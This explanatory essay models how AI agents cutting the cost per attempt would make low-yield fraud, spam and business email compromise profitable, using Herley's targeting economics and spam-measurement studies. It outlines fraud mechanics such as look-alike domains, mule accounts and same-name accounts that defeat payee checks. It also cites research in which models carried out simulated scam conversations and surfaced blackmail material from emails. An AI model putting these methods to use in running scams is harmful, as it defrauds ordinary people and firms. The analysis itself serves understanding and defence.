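# How cheap autonomous agents change the economics of low-yield fraud

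## What is low-yield fraud, and when does it pay?

Low-yield fraud is the use of deception to take money or property when the expected takings per attempt are very small. An attempt is one approach to one target, from first contact to payment or failure. Much fraud now travels by email, text message and chat, where one person can approach thousands of strangers in a day. Most of those strangers ignore the message, or a filter removes it before they see it. The fraudster may still profit, because one more message costs almost nothing.

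A fraud can have a low yield because it rarely succeeds. One pharmacy spam campaign in 2008, for example, made about one sale for every twelve million messages. The yield can also be low because each victim loses only a small sum. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) studied a scam common on buy-and-sell sites, in which a seller lists furniture for free, asks for $35 or $70 in advance to deliver it, and never turns up. Such a scam makes sense only in bulk, which, as Squire points out, used to mean paying people to talk to the victims.

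Much of the fraud against firms is also low-yield, even though firms lose far larger sums. In business email compromise (BEC), someone poses by email as an executive, colleague or supplier to make a firm send or redirect a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) recorded 24,768 BEC complaints in 2025 and losses of $3.05 billion, about $123,000 per complaint. These complaints leave out most failed attempts, because people rarely file a complaint about an email they deleted. Microsoft's (2026) review of email threats from April to June counted 3.9 million BEC attacks in June alone. The two counts cover different populations and periods, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a success rate, but the gap between them makes it unlikely that more than a small share of attempts succeed.

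In invoice fraud, the fraudster gets someone to pay a false invoice, or to pay a real one into the wrong account. It overlaps with business email compromise (BEC).

### One invoice, from target to cash-out

Between August 3 and 5, 2026, someone sent more than a million emails carrying a fake supplier invoice. The campaign, which Microsoft (2026) analyzed in a September post on executive impersonation, is a good example of low-yield fraud.

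The fraudster first looks for a firm that pays suppliers by bank transfer, the name of its chief executive, and an address that reaches accounts payable, the people who pay the bills. Much of this is public, so getting it takes only the time to look it up. Billing for a real debt takes more information. In a campaign that Microsoft observed on June 1, the fraudster posed as sales executives and asked firms for their aging reports, which list the customers who owe a firm money and how overdue they are. Anyone holding such a report knows whom to bill and roughly how much to ask for.

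Preparation comes next. On July 31 the August fraudster registered a web domain resembling that of ServiceNow, a business software company that had no part in the fraud, and a second domain to receive replies. The campaign also needed accounts with several email delivery services and a template for the message. Microsoft found signs that an AI model had helped with the template, but cautioned that they do not establish how much of the content AI produced. This preparation takes about the same money and work whether the campaign reaches ten firms or ten thousand.

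Sending the emails was the cheap part, since bulk email services charge a small fraction of a cent per message. Software copied each target's company name and executive's name into a template. The recipient saw a note, apparently from the firm's own chief executive, approving an invoice of nearly $50,000 for a software subscription. Below the note were the invoice and then an invented exchange between the chief executive and ServiceNow's president.

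Some clerks reply to ask for a PDF, a purchase order number or the reason the bank details are new, and somebody has to answer promptly and plausibly. The fraudster pays for that labour each time a target replies. The conversation matters even more in most BEC than it did in August. By Microsoft's count, 87–92% of first emails between April and June were generic openers. The request for money comes after some back-and-forth.

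A satisfied clerk sends the money to a mule account, a bank or payment account that receives stolen money and passes it on. The clerk's bank may first run payee verification, which checks that the name given for a payment matches the holder of the receiving account. A mule account in a stranger's name should fail that check, so a fraudster has good reason to open one in the supplier's name, even if it takes considerable effort. The Lithuanian fraudster Evaldas Rimasauskas did this in about 2013. According to Africa Check, he and unnamed associates registered a company in Latvia with the same name as a supplier of Google and Facebook. He opened bank accounts in that name in Latvia and Cyprus before sending the emails.

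The last step is the cash-out. Rimasauskas took more than $120 million. According to the US Department of Justice, the money then went to accounts in Latvia, Cyprus, Slovakia, Lithuania, Hungary and Hong Kong, and the banks received forged invoices, contracts and letters to explain the large transfers.

Smaller operators depend on other people's accounts. Security Boulevard's *Operation Wire Wire* (2018) describes a chain of money mules in Florida. A coordinator told the mules over WhatsApp what sums to expect, where to wire them and how much commission to withdraw. Each mule split the commission with a recruiter. When a bank closed an account, the mule opened another one elsewhere, and the best mules became recruiters themselves. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes fraudsters recruiting unwitting mules through job offers and romance scams. Other accounts are held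 in the names of people who don't exist. In a 2020 case in Charlotte, the US Department of Justice alleged that one man had used fake documents to open several mule accounts and laundered the proceeds of BEC through them.

Everyone in the chain expects to be paid. In another indictment, the US Department of Justice alleged that two launderers moved more than $4.5 million and kept a percentage of it. The fraudster therefore ends up with less than the clerk sent, and sometimes with nothing. A firm that notices quickly can ask its bank to recall the transfer, which the FBI's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) recommends doing first.

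### The profit condition

Five quantities are enough to describe the economics of a campaign like this.

- N is the number of attempts.
- p, the conversion rate, is the share of attempts that end with money reaching the fraudster. A click or a reply is not a conversion, and neither is a payment that the bank claws back in time.
- c, the cost per attempt or marginal cost, is what one more attempt costs the fraudster. It covers research, sending and conversation, averaged over the few targets who reply and the many who do not.
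- G, the net gain, is what the fraudster keeps from one success after paying to move and launder the money.
- F is the fixed cost: the domains, the template, the software.

On average N attempts produce pN successes, and each success is worth G. Every attempt costs c, whether it works or not. The expected profit is therefore

profit = N(pG − c) − F

Once the fraudster has spent F, each further attempt adds pG − c, which is a gain if p is larger than c/G, the break-even conversion rate. To make a profit overall, the fraudster needs more than F/(pG − c) attempts. If p is smaller than c/G, more attempts only increase the loss.

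Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, came to the same threshold from the other end, by asking how many people in a population are worth approaching. A viable target is a person or firm that would pay if approached, and the density d is the share of the population that consists of viable targets. The rest are false positives from the fraudster's point of view: targets who absorb work and never pay. (Defenders have false positives of their own, honest items that they flag as fraud.) Herley shows that approaching everyone pays if

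d > C/(G + C)

where C is the cost of an attack. This looks different from c/G, but only because Herley's G is what remains after the attack's own cost. Put G − c in place of Herley's G, and c in place of C, and the right-hand side becomes c/(G − c + c), which is c/G. In Herley's example 1% of people are viable, and a success then has to bring in 99 times the cost of an attempt, or 100 times before subtracting that cost.

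The conversion rate p equals the density d only if the fraudster approaches people at random and every viable target approached pays. In practice, spam filters block some messages to viable targets, which lowers p below d. A fraudster who chooses targets well can raise p above d.

### A thousandfold fall in cost

Suppose a successful attempt earns the fraudster $1,000. If each attempt takes $20 of labour, the break-even success rate is 20/1,000, or one in 50. If each attempt costs 2 cents, the break-even rate is 0.002%, or one in 50,000. The table applies both costs to four frauds that differ only in how often they succeed.

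| Conversion rate | Expected takings per attempt (pG) | Profit per attempt at c = $20 | Profit per attempt at c = $0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $50.00 | $30.00 | $49.98 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.00 | −$19.00 | $0.98 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $0.05 | −$19.95 | $0.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.01 | −$19.99 | −$0.01 |

Cheap attempts save $19.98 in every row, but the effect on profit depends on the success rate. At one success in 20, the fraud was already profitable, and the saving raises profit by about two thirds. At one in 1,000 or one in 20,000, the fraud would have lost money using human labour but makes money using agents. Each success has to cover the cost of the failed attempts as well as its own, so the cost per success is c/p. At one in 20,000, that is $400,000 of labour, or $400 of computing, to win $1,000.

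A small gain per victim (G) limits profit in the same way as a low success rate (p). Suppose a fraudster charges a $35 delivery fee and keeps all of it. If a person's time costs $5 per conversation, the fraudster breaks even when one buyer in seven pays. At 2 cents per conversation, the break-even rate falls to one in 1,750.

At a profit of 3 cents per attempt, though, a fraudster who spent $10,000 setting up the campaign needs about 333,000 attempts to recover it. The formula also gives only an average. Someone who makes 20,000 attempts at a success rate of one in 20,000 has a 37% chance of no successes, so a fraud with such a low conversion rate has to run on a large scale to provide a dependable income.

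### What an agent does that a script cannot

Bulk email has been cheap for decades, but it did not bring the whole cost of an attempt down to 2 cents. The June 1 campaign shows why. It used a mail-merge-style script, which inserts names into a fixed text. Microsoft reports that the campaign reached more than 67,000 users at more than 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The script filled in the name of the impersonated executive and addressed shared mailboxes, such as payroll's, so the fraudster did not have to look up individuals. A tracking image in each message showed who had opened it.

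But the campaign's messages contained no malicious link or attachment, so they worked only if the recipient replied and somebody continued the conversation. Suppose 1% replied (an invented figure). At ten minutes each, the resulting 670 conversations would take one person about 112 hours. The script had cut the cost of sending the opening messages to almost nothing, but a person still had to do most of the work.

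An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as search, email or payment. It can read about a firm and its suppliers before writing, answer the clerk's question about the purchase order, and write again two days later if the clerk doesn't reply. These tasks made up most of the $20. In Squire's simulated marketplace chats, the models cost about 2.5 cents per payment, although the buyers were models too. Squire notes that a working scam still needs a listing, an account that survives content moderation and a way to move the money, none of which the test covered.

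Where the agent runs matters because an agent platform, the company that hosts or sells the model or agent service, can in principle watch for misuse and close a fraudster's account. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's oversight, so a fraudster who uses one on private machines may have no such company to get past.

### The other terms move too

It is convenient to hold p, G and F still while c falls a thousandfold, and probably wrong.

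The fixed cost, F, may rise, because somebody has to build and maintain the agent's machinery. High volume also uses up accounts. The August campaign used multiple sending accounts and banked with multiple institutions, and a fraudster whose accounts keep closing must keep replacing them. But if a criminal supplier sells the machinery ready-made, F falls for everyone who buys it.

Cheap agents could raise or lower the conversion rate. An agent that does its research and answers questions well should convert more targets than a script does. But when attempts cost almost nothing, it also makes sense for the fraudster to contact people who are less likely to pay, which lowers the average rate. Another attempt is still expected to be profitable if the next target's chance of paying exceeds c/G, whatever the average over the whole list.

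G could also fall, because the stolen money has to be paid into an account. If successful frauds multiply faster than people willing or gullible enough to lend their accounts, mules and launderers can charge more, and the fraudster keeps less. But an ordinary fall in G would not offset the fall in c. If the net gain halved to $500, the break-even success rate would still be only one in 25,000 when an attempt costs 2 cents. Fully offsetting a thousandfold fall in c would take a thousandfold fall in pG.

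*A Profitless Endeavor*, a study by Herley and Dinei Florêncio of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords and the like), treats the pool of victims as an overgrazed common. Anyone can enter, the pool recovers slowly, and phishers keep arriving until the average one earns only what he or she could earn doing something else. If that is right, cheaper attempts would attract more fraudsters until most of the extra profit was gone. This would help the people targeted very little, because the number of attempts could rise and stay high even if the average fraudster earned no more than before.

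## How did spam earn money from one sale in twelve million messages?

Until 2008, nobody outside the spam trade had a good measurement of how often spam led to a sale, and estimates of its earnings varied widely. Joshua Corman of IBM said that spam sent by Storm, a network of hijacked computers, brought in "millions and millions of dollars every day". For *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) infiltrated Storm and measured how often its spam led to a sale. They estimated that its pharmacy spam, the larger of the two main kinds it sent, brought in about $7,000 a day.

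The shops behind pharmacy spam had suppliers who shipped drugs, though often counterfeit ones, so it isn't quite fraud in the sense used so far. But the profit condition is the same, and nobody has measured another conversion rate this low as directly.

### Counting sales from inside a botnet

A botnet is a group of computers that malware has put under a stranger's control. The Storm botnet had three layers. A few master servers held the message templates and address lists. Thousands of infected machines, called workers, sent the emails. Other infected machines, called proxies, relayed orders from the servers to the workers and delivery reports from the workers to the servers.

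Storm turned an infected machine into a proxy if outside computers could connect to it. The researchers therefore infected machines of their own, ran eight as proxies, and edited the instructions that passed through them to the workers. The workers kept sending spam to the same people, but the links now led to websites the researchers had built. One was a close copy of the pharmacy that Storm advertised. Visitors could browse and fill a cart. Clicking "Checkout" brought up an error page, and the researchers counted that click as a sale.

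The researchers argue that their study could only reduce harm, because the spam would have gone out anyway and their copy of the shop took no card numbers.

Security firms run crawlers that follow the links in spam, and these made about 87% of the non-image requests to the pharmacy site. The researchers filtered them out by their behaviour. Some may still have been counted as visits, but none reached the checkout, so they don't affect the count of sales.

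### From 347 million addresses to 28 sales

The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008. The researchers also followed two shorter campaigns that spread Storm itself, one disguised as an electronic postcard and the other as an April Fool's joke. On their copy of the postcard site, they replaced the malware with a harmless program that reported back when somebody ran it.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
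|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 | 10,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Checkout clicks, or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Addresses per conversion | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |
| Visits per conversion | 376 | 12 | 12 |

Mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of the pharmacy messages. The rest failed because the address was dead or the server refused the sender. An accepted message could still end up in a junk folder. The researchers couldn't estimate how many messages reached an inbox overall, but fewer than one in 10,000 of those sent to their Gmail test accounts did. About one in 7,900 accepted messages led to a visit, and one in 376 visits reached the checkout.

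The sales rate depends on what is counted. The campaign made one sale per 12.4 million addresses on the list, but one per three million messages that a mail server accepted. The list contained many repeats, and counting each of its about 214 million different addresses only once gives one sale per 7.6 million. The first rate is the right one for a spammer who pays per message sent.

The two malware campaigns had conversion rates 47 and 70 times the pharmacy's, and most of that difference arose on the website. The emails drew visits at more similar rates, with one visit per 33,000 addresses for the pharmacy, one per 22,000 for the malware postcard and one per 15,000 for the malware April Fool's joke. Once on the site, one visitor in 12 ran the free program the malware campaigns offered, compared with one in 376 who tried to spend about $100 at the pharmacy.

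An infection didn't directly earn the fraudster money, but it gave Storm another machine to send from. Storm needed a steady supply of new machines because many mail servers refuse email from machines on shared blacklists. The researchers monitored one such blacklist and found that workers added to it during the study were listed after a median of an hour and a half. They estimate that the malware campaigns could bring in between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day.

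### Why buying the sending would have lost money

The 28 carts came to $2,731.88, and all but one of the orders were for "male-enhancement" drugs. The spammer would have kept only part of this, because pharmacy spam generally worked through affiliate programmes, which supplied the shop, took the payment, shipped the drugs and paid the spammer a commission. *Show Me the Money*, a later study by the same group (Kanich, Weaver and colleagues), put the usual commission at 30–50%. At 50%, the spammer would have earned $1,366 from the campaign.

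Hired spammers charged a little under $80 per million messages, according to the anecdotal reports that the 2008 study relied on. At that price, sending the campaign would have cost more than $25,000, over nine times what the shop would have taken in and nearly twenty times the commission.

Each message cost about $0.00008 to send (c in the profit condition) and each sale earned about $49 in commission (G), so the sender needed one sale per 610,000 messages to break even. The actual rate was one sale per 12.4 million messages. At that rate, the sender could have paid no more than about $4 per million messages without losing money on the commission.

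Yet Storm kept sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suggest that the botnet's owners were advertising the pharmacy on their own behalf. The evidence is circumstantial but decent. The address lists for the pharmacy and malware campaigns had virtually the same mix of email providers, and only the owners had a reason to run the malware campaigns. Both sets of lists also included addresses that Storm had harvested from victims' hard drives. Storm's smaller campaigns had neither feature, so outside customers may have paid for those.

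An owner pays no fee per message, so the main expense is F, the fixed cost of building and maintaining the botnet. The researchers guess that this equals the wages of two or three good programmers. They very cautiously extrapolate to sales of $3.5 million a year for the whole network, half of it commission. With c close to zero, each message added about 0.0004 cents to profit, and the owner could send billions.

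By using the messages to earn $4 per million, the owner gave up the $80 per million that somebody else might have paid for them. This makes sense only if the owner had sending capacity that nobody wanted to buy, which seems likely. The researchers' proxies handled roughly 1.5% of the network, which implies that the whole network sent some 23 billion pharmacy emails in 26 days. At the retail price, that much sending would have cost about $1.9 million, and a customer would have needed a product that sold some twenty times better than these pills to break even. Kanich and colleagues similarly conclude that the market for hired sending had not grown large or efficient enough to push the price down. Profitable spam therefore needed an organisation that could do everything itself.

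A few such organisations seem to have sent much of the world's spam. Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) reports that when one big spammer went offline in 2009, global email traffic fell by a third.

### How much 28 sales can prove

The conversion rate is uncertain because it rests on only 28 sales. If the sales were independent, that count is compatible with a true average of about 19 to 40, or one sale per 9 to 19 million messages. This uncertainty hardly affects the comparison with paying for sending, because at $80 per million messages the campaign would have needed about 570 sales to break even.

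Other errors could be larger than the sampling error. Some customers who clicked "Checkout" may not have completed a payment. According to Visa, card issuers declined 14% of payments attempted without presenting a card, as in online shopping, in 2008. But satisfied customers may have ordered again, which the study could not measure. It also covered only one botnet and one pharmacy campaign in one spring. Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against using their conversion rates to justify assumptions about anything else.

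The 2011 follow-up does support the broader claim that such rates can sustain a business. Many spam-advertised shops numbered their orders consecutively, so two test purchases some days apart showed how many orders had come in between. From their own 156 purchases and order numbers that affiliates had posted on a forum, Kanich and colleagues estimated that seven pharmacies together received more than 82,000 orders a month. This is an upper bound, because the shops issued a number before the card payment cleared. GlavMed, the programme that Storm had advertised in 2008, took nearly 18,000 of these orders, worth about $1 million.

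Leaked accounts show that another programme, Rx–Promotion, took in $609,000 in 27 days. Refunds and disputed payments took about 10% of revenue, processing fees took 8.5%, and affiliates received roughly 40% of the income from successful orders. That left $270,000, or 44% of revenue, for drugs, administration and profit.

### A hundred dollars of cost for each dollar of revenue

A spammer who earns $4 per million messages has to send an enormous number of them, and other people have to carry, filter and delete them. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 in costs to others for every dollar of revenue.

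*The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) quotes a passage from the article that lists what those costs include. People waste time on spam and miss real messages that went to the junk folder. Firms pay for filtering and for servers with more than five times the capacity they would need without spam.

Both the cost and the revenue in this ratio are estimates. The cost of wasted time depends on how one values that time, and other authors had often put the total at $50 billion. The revenue figure is based on work by researchers who had infiltrated and monitored spammers. It is gross revenue, so the ratio of cost to profit would be even higher. The abstract also describes the cost as American and the revenue as worldwide, which would make the ratio too low.

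Storm's pharmacy campaign, which grossed $7.90 in sales per million messages, offers a rough check on the $200 million revenue estimate. Conversable Economist puts spam volume at about 100 billion emails a day, so $200 million a year comes to about $5.50 per million messages. The two figures are not fully independent, but they are close enough to make the revenue estimate believable. At the same volume, the $20 billion comes to around $550 per million.

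The spammer pays almost none of that $550, so it doesn't affect the decision to send. A barely profitable fraud can still do a great deal of damage, mostly to people who never fall for it.

### Nobody had to answer

Spam, including scams, phishing and malware, made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, according to the security company Kaspersky (2026). According to Google's undated page *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, which would be about 14 billion a day. Google says it blocks more than 99.9% of spam. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* repeated that figure in January 2026, just after the filter had failed.

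A conversion rate of one in 12 million was profitable because sending messages was almost free and Storm had to do little else. Its software shuffled words and subject lines to get past filters, but everyone got the same offer and nobody read any replies. A visit cost Storm's owner hardly more than an ignored email, because interested people clicked, picked a product and went to the checkout on their own, and a real shop would have taken their card details there automatically.

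If each of the 10,522 visits had instead required a five-minute conversation, one person would have worked about 877 hours for the $1,366 commission, or $1.56 an hour. With an AI agent at the illustrative 2 cents per conversation, the same visits would have cost $210, which the owner of a botnet could afford.

An agent that researched and wrote to every address on the list, at 2 cents each, would have cost about $7 million. Two cents is very little for a conversation, but it is 250 times what a hired botnet charged to send a spam email. With $49 to gain from each sale, 2-cent attempts break even at one sale in about 2,400, and pill spam made one in twelve million.

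## Why did human labour keep most people from being targeted?

Nobody had to answer the recipients of Storm's pill spam, but when a fraud needs research or conversation, someone has to do that work for every target, including those who never pay. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued in a series of papers that this is why most people never encounter most kinds of attack, even if they are careless.

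### Mass attacks and targeted attacks

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, sorts attacks by how their cost grows. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people it reaches. Once the infrastructure is in place, as Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* points out, sending ten million phishing emails costs barely more than sending five million. A non-scalable or targeted attack takes effort for every person, so twice as many people cost twice as much. If C(N) is the cost of attacking N people, then

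scalable: C(2N) is much less than 2 × C(N)

targeted: C(2N) = 2 × C(N)

Some frauds start as scalable attacks and become non-scalable. In the Nigerian scam, a stranger promises a share of a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, describes it as a scalable email campaign followed by manual persuasion of whoever replies. Spear phishing is non-scalable from the start because it uses information about the particular target.

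To show how much manual work limits an attacker's reach, Herley (2010) supposes that Storm's pharmacy campaign broke even, which would mean its 350 million emails cost about $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who puts an hour of minimum-wage work into each person can reach 386 people. The spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many, so the targeted attacker has to earn about 900,000 times as much per person to do equally well.

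A better success rate will rarely make up that much. Herley cites an experiment in which a generic phishing email fooled 16% of recipients and a personalised one fooled 72%, 4.5 times as many. Even an email that fooled everybody would do only about six times better than the generic one. Pill spam is an exception because its success rate was so low that a targeted attacker could match its 28 sales by persuading one person in 14. But mass attackers also flood the market with whatever they steal, which lowers its price without reducing the cost of the targeted attacker's labour.

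The spammer couldn't afford to personalise either. Storm made $7.90 in sales per million messages. If personalising them had made the success rate 4.5 times as high, it would have added about $28, enough to pay for less than four hours of minimum-wage work on all million emails. Herley concludes that a scalable attack has to be entirely automated.

The targeted attacker must therefore look for people who have much more to lose than the average. This works only if wealth is concentrated among a few people and the attacker can identify them. Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at 1.8%. That figure seems too low, but the argument holds as long as wealth is distributed so unequally that most people have less than the average and so aren't worth an hour of the attacker's time.

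### A million dogs' names

An attack on a crowd has to make money on average, counting the many people for whom it fails. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of people who use their dog's name as a password. An attacker could look up the name, but doesn't know who these people are. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs may open an occasional bank account, but it costs far more than the names are worth.

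Suppose, using invented numbers, that finding each name takes $2 of labour and one name in 10,000 opens an account from which the attacker can keep $2,000. A million names then cost $2 million and bring in $200,000. The 100 people with bad passwords are safe because the attacker cannot tell them apart from the other 999,900. If software can find each name for 2 cents, the million names cost $20,000 and the attack makes a profit of $180,000, even though nobody's password has become weaker.

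Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, see the same division across computer crime. An attacker could put a lot of effort into one valuable target or use one crude method on millions, but almost never both. They argue that language models will make it possible to do both at once. In one of their tests, models searched for secrets in the Enron archive, which holds half a million emails from 150 employees of the bankrupt energy company. The search for passwords and card numbers cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest services, or less than 70 cents per employee. A model also found, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a blackmailer could use. A thief would still have to break into the mailboxes first, but reading half a million emails would no longer be a serious expense.

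### Choosing whom to work on

Some people are visibly better prospects than others, so a fraudster can approach only the most promising ones. Herley (2012) works out how many people are worth approaching.

Suppose the fraudster gives everyone a score based on whatever is observable, such as job, address or employer. Viable targets tend to score higher than the rest, but the two groups overlap. The fraudster picks a threshold and works on everyone above it. Let t be the share of viable targets who score above the threshold, and f the share of non-viable ones who do. With density d, the expected profit per head of the whole population is

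d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·c

The first term is the gain from viable targets, and the second is the labour wasted on everyone else. (As in Herley's version, G is here also net of the attempt's own cost, a negligible difference when G is $2,000.)

Lowering the threshold raises both t and f. A graph of t against f, as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest, is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left, where the fraudster works on nobody, to the top right, where the fraudster works on everybody. If the score is useful, the curve climbs steeply at first, because the top scorers include a large share of the viable targets and few of the others. It flattens as the fraudster reaches people who look less promising. A worthless score gives a straight diagonal line.

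If the fraudster lowers the threshold a little, t rises by Δt and f by Δf. This adds d·G·Δt to the gain and (1 − d)·c·Δf to the cost. It is worth continuing until the two are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

Δt/Δf = ((1 − d)/d) × (c/G)

This number is larger when viable targets are rarer, and when the cost of an attempt, c, is higher relative to the gain from a success, G. If it is large, the fraudster should stay on the steep part of the curve at the far left and approach only the best prospects. At the stopping point, the fraudster finds one more viable target for every G/c people who won't pay.

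### A million people at $20 each

In a hypothetical population of a million people, one in 10,000 is viable, which makes 100 viable targets. An attempt costs $20 in labour and a success is worth $2,000. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for non-viable people and on 2 for viable ones. This score is quite good, since a random viable target outranks a random non-viable person 92% of the time.

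The best slope is 9,999 × 20/2,000, or about 100. For these two bell curves, the slope at a threshold of x is e^(2x − 2), so the fraudster should pursue only people who score above 3.30. About 9.6% of viable targets do, along with 0.048% of everyone else, so the fraudster works on about 10 people who will pay and 479 who won't. The gain is $19,300 and the wasted labour costs $9,600, which leaves a profit of about $9,700.

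A fraudster who approached the whole million would lose $19.8 million. The other 90 viable targets would all pay if approached, but they look so much like everyone else that finding them costs more than they are worth.

The scoring also has to be very cheap. A profit of $9,700 on a million people is about 1 cent per person, so the fraud loses money if looking each person up costs more than a cent. Herley assumes this cost is small, but it wouldn't be for anything as hard to discover as a dog's name.

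Real fraudsters would probably be more cautious than the formula implies. Herley considers one who has $10,000, spends $20 per attempt and succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. This fraudster has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. Someone afraid of this might target only people who each offer at least a 1 in 20 chance of success. In the example above, that raises the slope to 500, and the fraudster reaches fewer than two of the 100 viable targets.

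Scoring people well also takes practice. A fraudster learns what victims look like by finding a lot of them, but if victims are rare, finding them requires already scoring people well, which Herley calls a Catch-22.

In this model, everybody can be vulnerable even though almost nobody is attacked. Herley imagines 10,000 different frauds, each of which would work on a different 0.01% of people, so that everyone would fall for one of them. But fewer than 1% of people become victims if a success brings in 20 times the cost of an attempt and the fraudster's score ranks people correctly 90% of the time.

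### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

Herley found that 51% of the Nigerian-type scam emails catalogued on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and 34% named another West African country. Most people who use email have heard of this scam, so mentioning Nigeria seems foolish.

Herley argues that the letter's absurd story filters out people who are unlikely to pay. Sending the letter costs almost nothing, and most of the expense comes from corresponding with those who reply. The scammer therefore wants replies only from people gullible enough to pay in the end, but can't identify them in advance. People who have heard of the scam, search for it online or ask a sensible relative delete the letter. A more believable letter would attract more people who eventually pay, but also many who catch on after a week of correspondence.

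Suppose a scammer sends a million copies of an absurd letter and gets 50 replies, and five of those people pay $2,000 each. A million copies of a believable letter get 1,000 replies, and ten of those people pay $2,000 each. If each conversation costs $20 in labour, the scammer makes a profit of $9,000 from the absurd letter and nothing from the believable one, because the 1,000 conversations cost as much as the victims pay. At 2 cents per conversation, the profit is just under $10,000 from the absurd letter and just under $20,000 from the believable one.

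Dark Reading, a security news site, questioned whether generative AI would help scammers at all, citing Herley's view that the scam is obvious on purpose. By Herley's own reasoning, though, being obvious helps the scammer only while conversation is expensive. A scammer who uses AI only to polish the letter, and still answers replies by hand, could end up worse off.

### The same million people at 2 cents each

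If the cost of an attempt falls from $20 to 2 cents, the best slope falls from 100 to 0.1. The threshold then drops from 3.30 to −0.15, which is below the average score of people who will never pay.

| Per million people | c = $20 | c = $0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Viable targets worked on (of 100) | 10 | 98 |
| Others worked on (of 999,900) | 479 | 560,000 |
| Conversion rate | 1 in 51 | 1 in 5,700 |
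| Profit at the best threshold | $9,700 | $186,000 |
| Profit from approaching everyone | −$19.8 million | $180,000 |

Fraudsters approach more than a thousand times as many people and defraud ten times as many. Nearly all the extra attempts fail, but the fraud becomes 19 times as profitable.

Choosing targets well also loses most of its value. At $20 per attempt, the score makes the difference between a modest profit and ruin, but at 2 cents it adds less than $6,000 to what the fraudster would earn by approaching everybody. This doesn't depend much on how good the score is. If the two bell curves are only one standard deviation apart, the profit per million people is less than a dollar at $20, so there is effectively no fraud, but it is $180,000 at 2 cents. If they are three standard deviations apart, the profits are $73,000 and $193,000. At 2 cents, a fraudster who is bad at choosing targets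 therefore earns nearly as much as an expert.

Herley's Catch-22 goes away too. Finding all 100 viable targets by brute force used to cost $20 million. It now costs $20,000, and the fraudster takes ten times that amount from the victims. The fraudster can then use these victims as examples to improve the score.

The calculation counts only the labour cost of approaching the wrong person. But people who see through a fraud can report it, and a fraudster who approaches 560,000 of them will probably lose some accounts. If those losses average 20 cents per non-viable target, on top of the 2 cents already counted, the fraudster should do some screening again to protect the accounts, approaching only 15% of the non-viable targets while still reaching 83% of the viable ones.

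### Wider targeting and better stories

According to the model, fraudsters who use agents to talk to their targets will have less need to screen out sceptics, so they will tell more plausible stories and approach people whom fraudsters used to ignore.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan applied Herley's argument to language models in *LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier on Security, 2023). They wrote that the labour of persuasion, not the number of replies, limited human-run scams. They also expected a flexible scammer with a subtle story to find a much larger pool of victims than one who claims to be a Nigerian king's son. If so, AI would raise the density d as well as lower the cost c, and the table above leaves out the rise in d.

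At these prices, even sceptical people can be profitable to target. In Squire's simulated furniture sales, guarded buyers, who wanted proof that the seller was a real, traceable person, still paid in 21% of the conversations in which the selling model complied. At $70 per payment, that averages less than $15 per conversation, which would not cover $20 of labour but covers a few cents of computing many times over. Real sceptics may be harder to persuade than simulated ones.

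Small language communities should also lose some of their protection. Ethical hacker Rachel Tobac told Axios (*AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch*, 2025) that an Icelandic client who had never worried about employees falling for phishing now did. Only about 350,000 people speak Icelandic comfortably. If they were like the million people in the example, a fraudster paying $20 per attempt would earn about $3,400 from the whole country, which would hardly justify finding an accomplice who writes good Icelandic. At 2 cents per attempt, the fraudster would earn $65,000 and could use a model to write the messages.

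In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, the programmer Manish Goregaokar says many people have felt safe because they are too smart for the Nigerian scam. He describes a con that might catch them. A company with a convincing website contacts a programmer about a job, holds several interviews and asks the victim to sign a confidentiality agreement. The signing page asks the victim to log in by email and steals the login. The victim doesn't get the job and suspects nothing.

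Goregaokar points out that none of this needs AI. The website and the fake interviews were too expensive to use on an ordinary person. Within days of his writing about the subject, a version of the scam hit at least five people who work on the programming language Rust. This is some evidence that elaborate cons are being aimed at ordinary professionals, though it doesn't establish that an AI agent did any of the work.

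### Did the absurd stories ever pay?

Herley counted which stories scammers send, but had no data on which ones make money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* calls this gap perhaps the weakest point of his theory. Beginners may send most of the Nigerian letters and earn next to nothing, while a few skilled scammers do well with other stories.

The article offers several other reasons why the story might persist. The first successful scammers were presumably Nigerian, and friends and relatives copied them, which would also explain why so many of the remaining letters name neighbouring countries. Some victims travel to check the deal, and a scammer in Nigeria can more easily fake a government office there than in Romania. Newcomers can't afford anything more elaborate. To test Herley's theory, the article suggests finding out where the senders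 really live. The theory would gain some support if many scammers from elsewhere pretended to be Nigerian despite the trouble involved.

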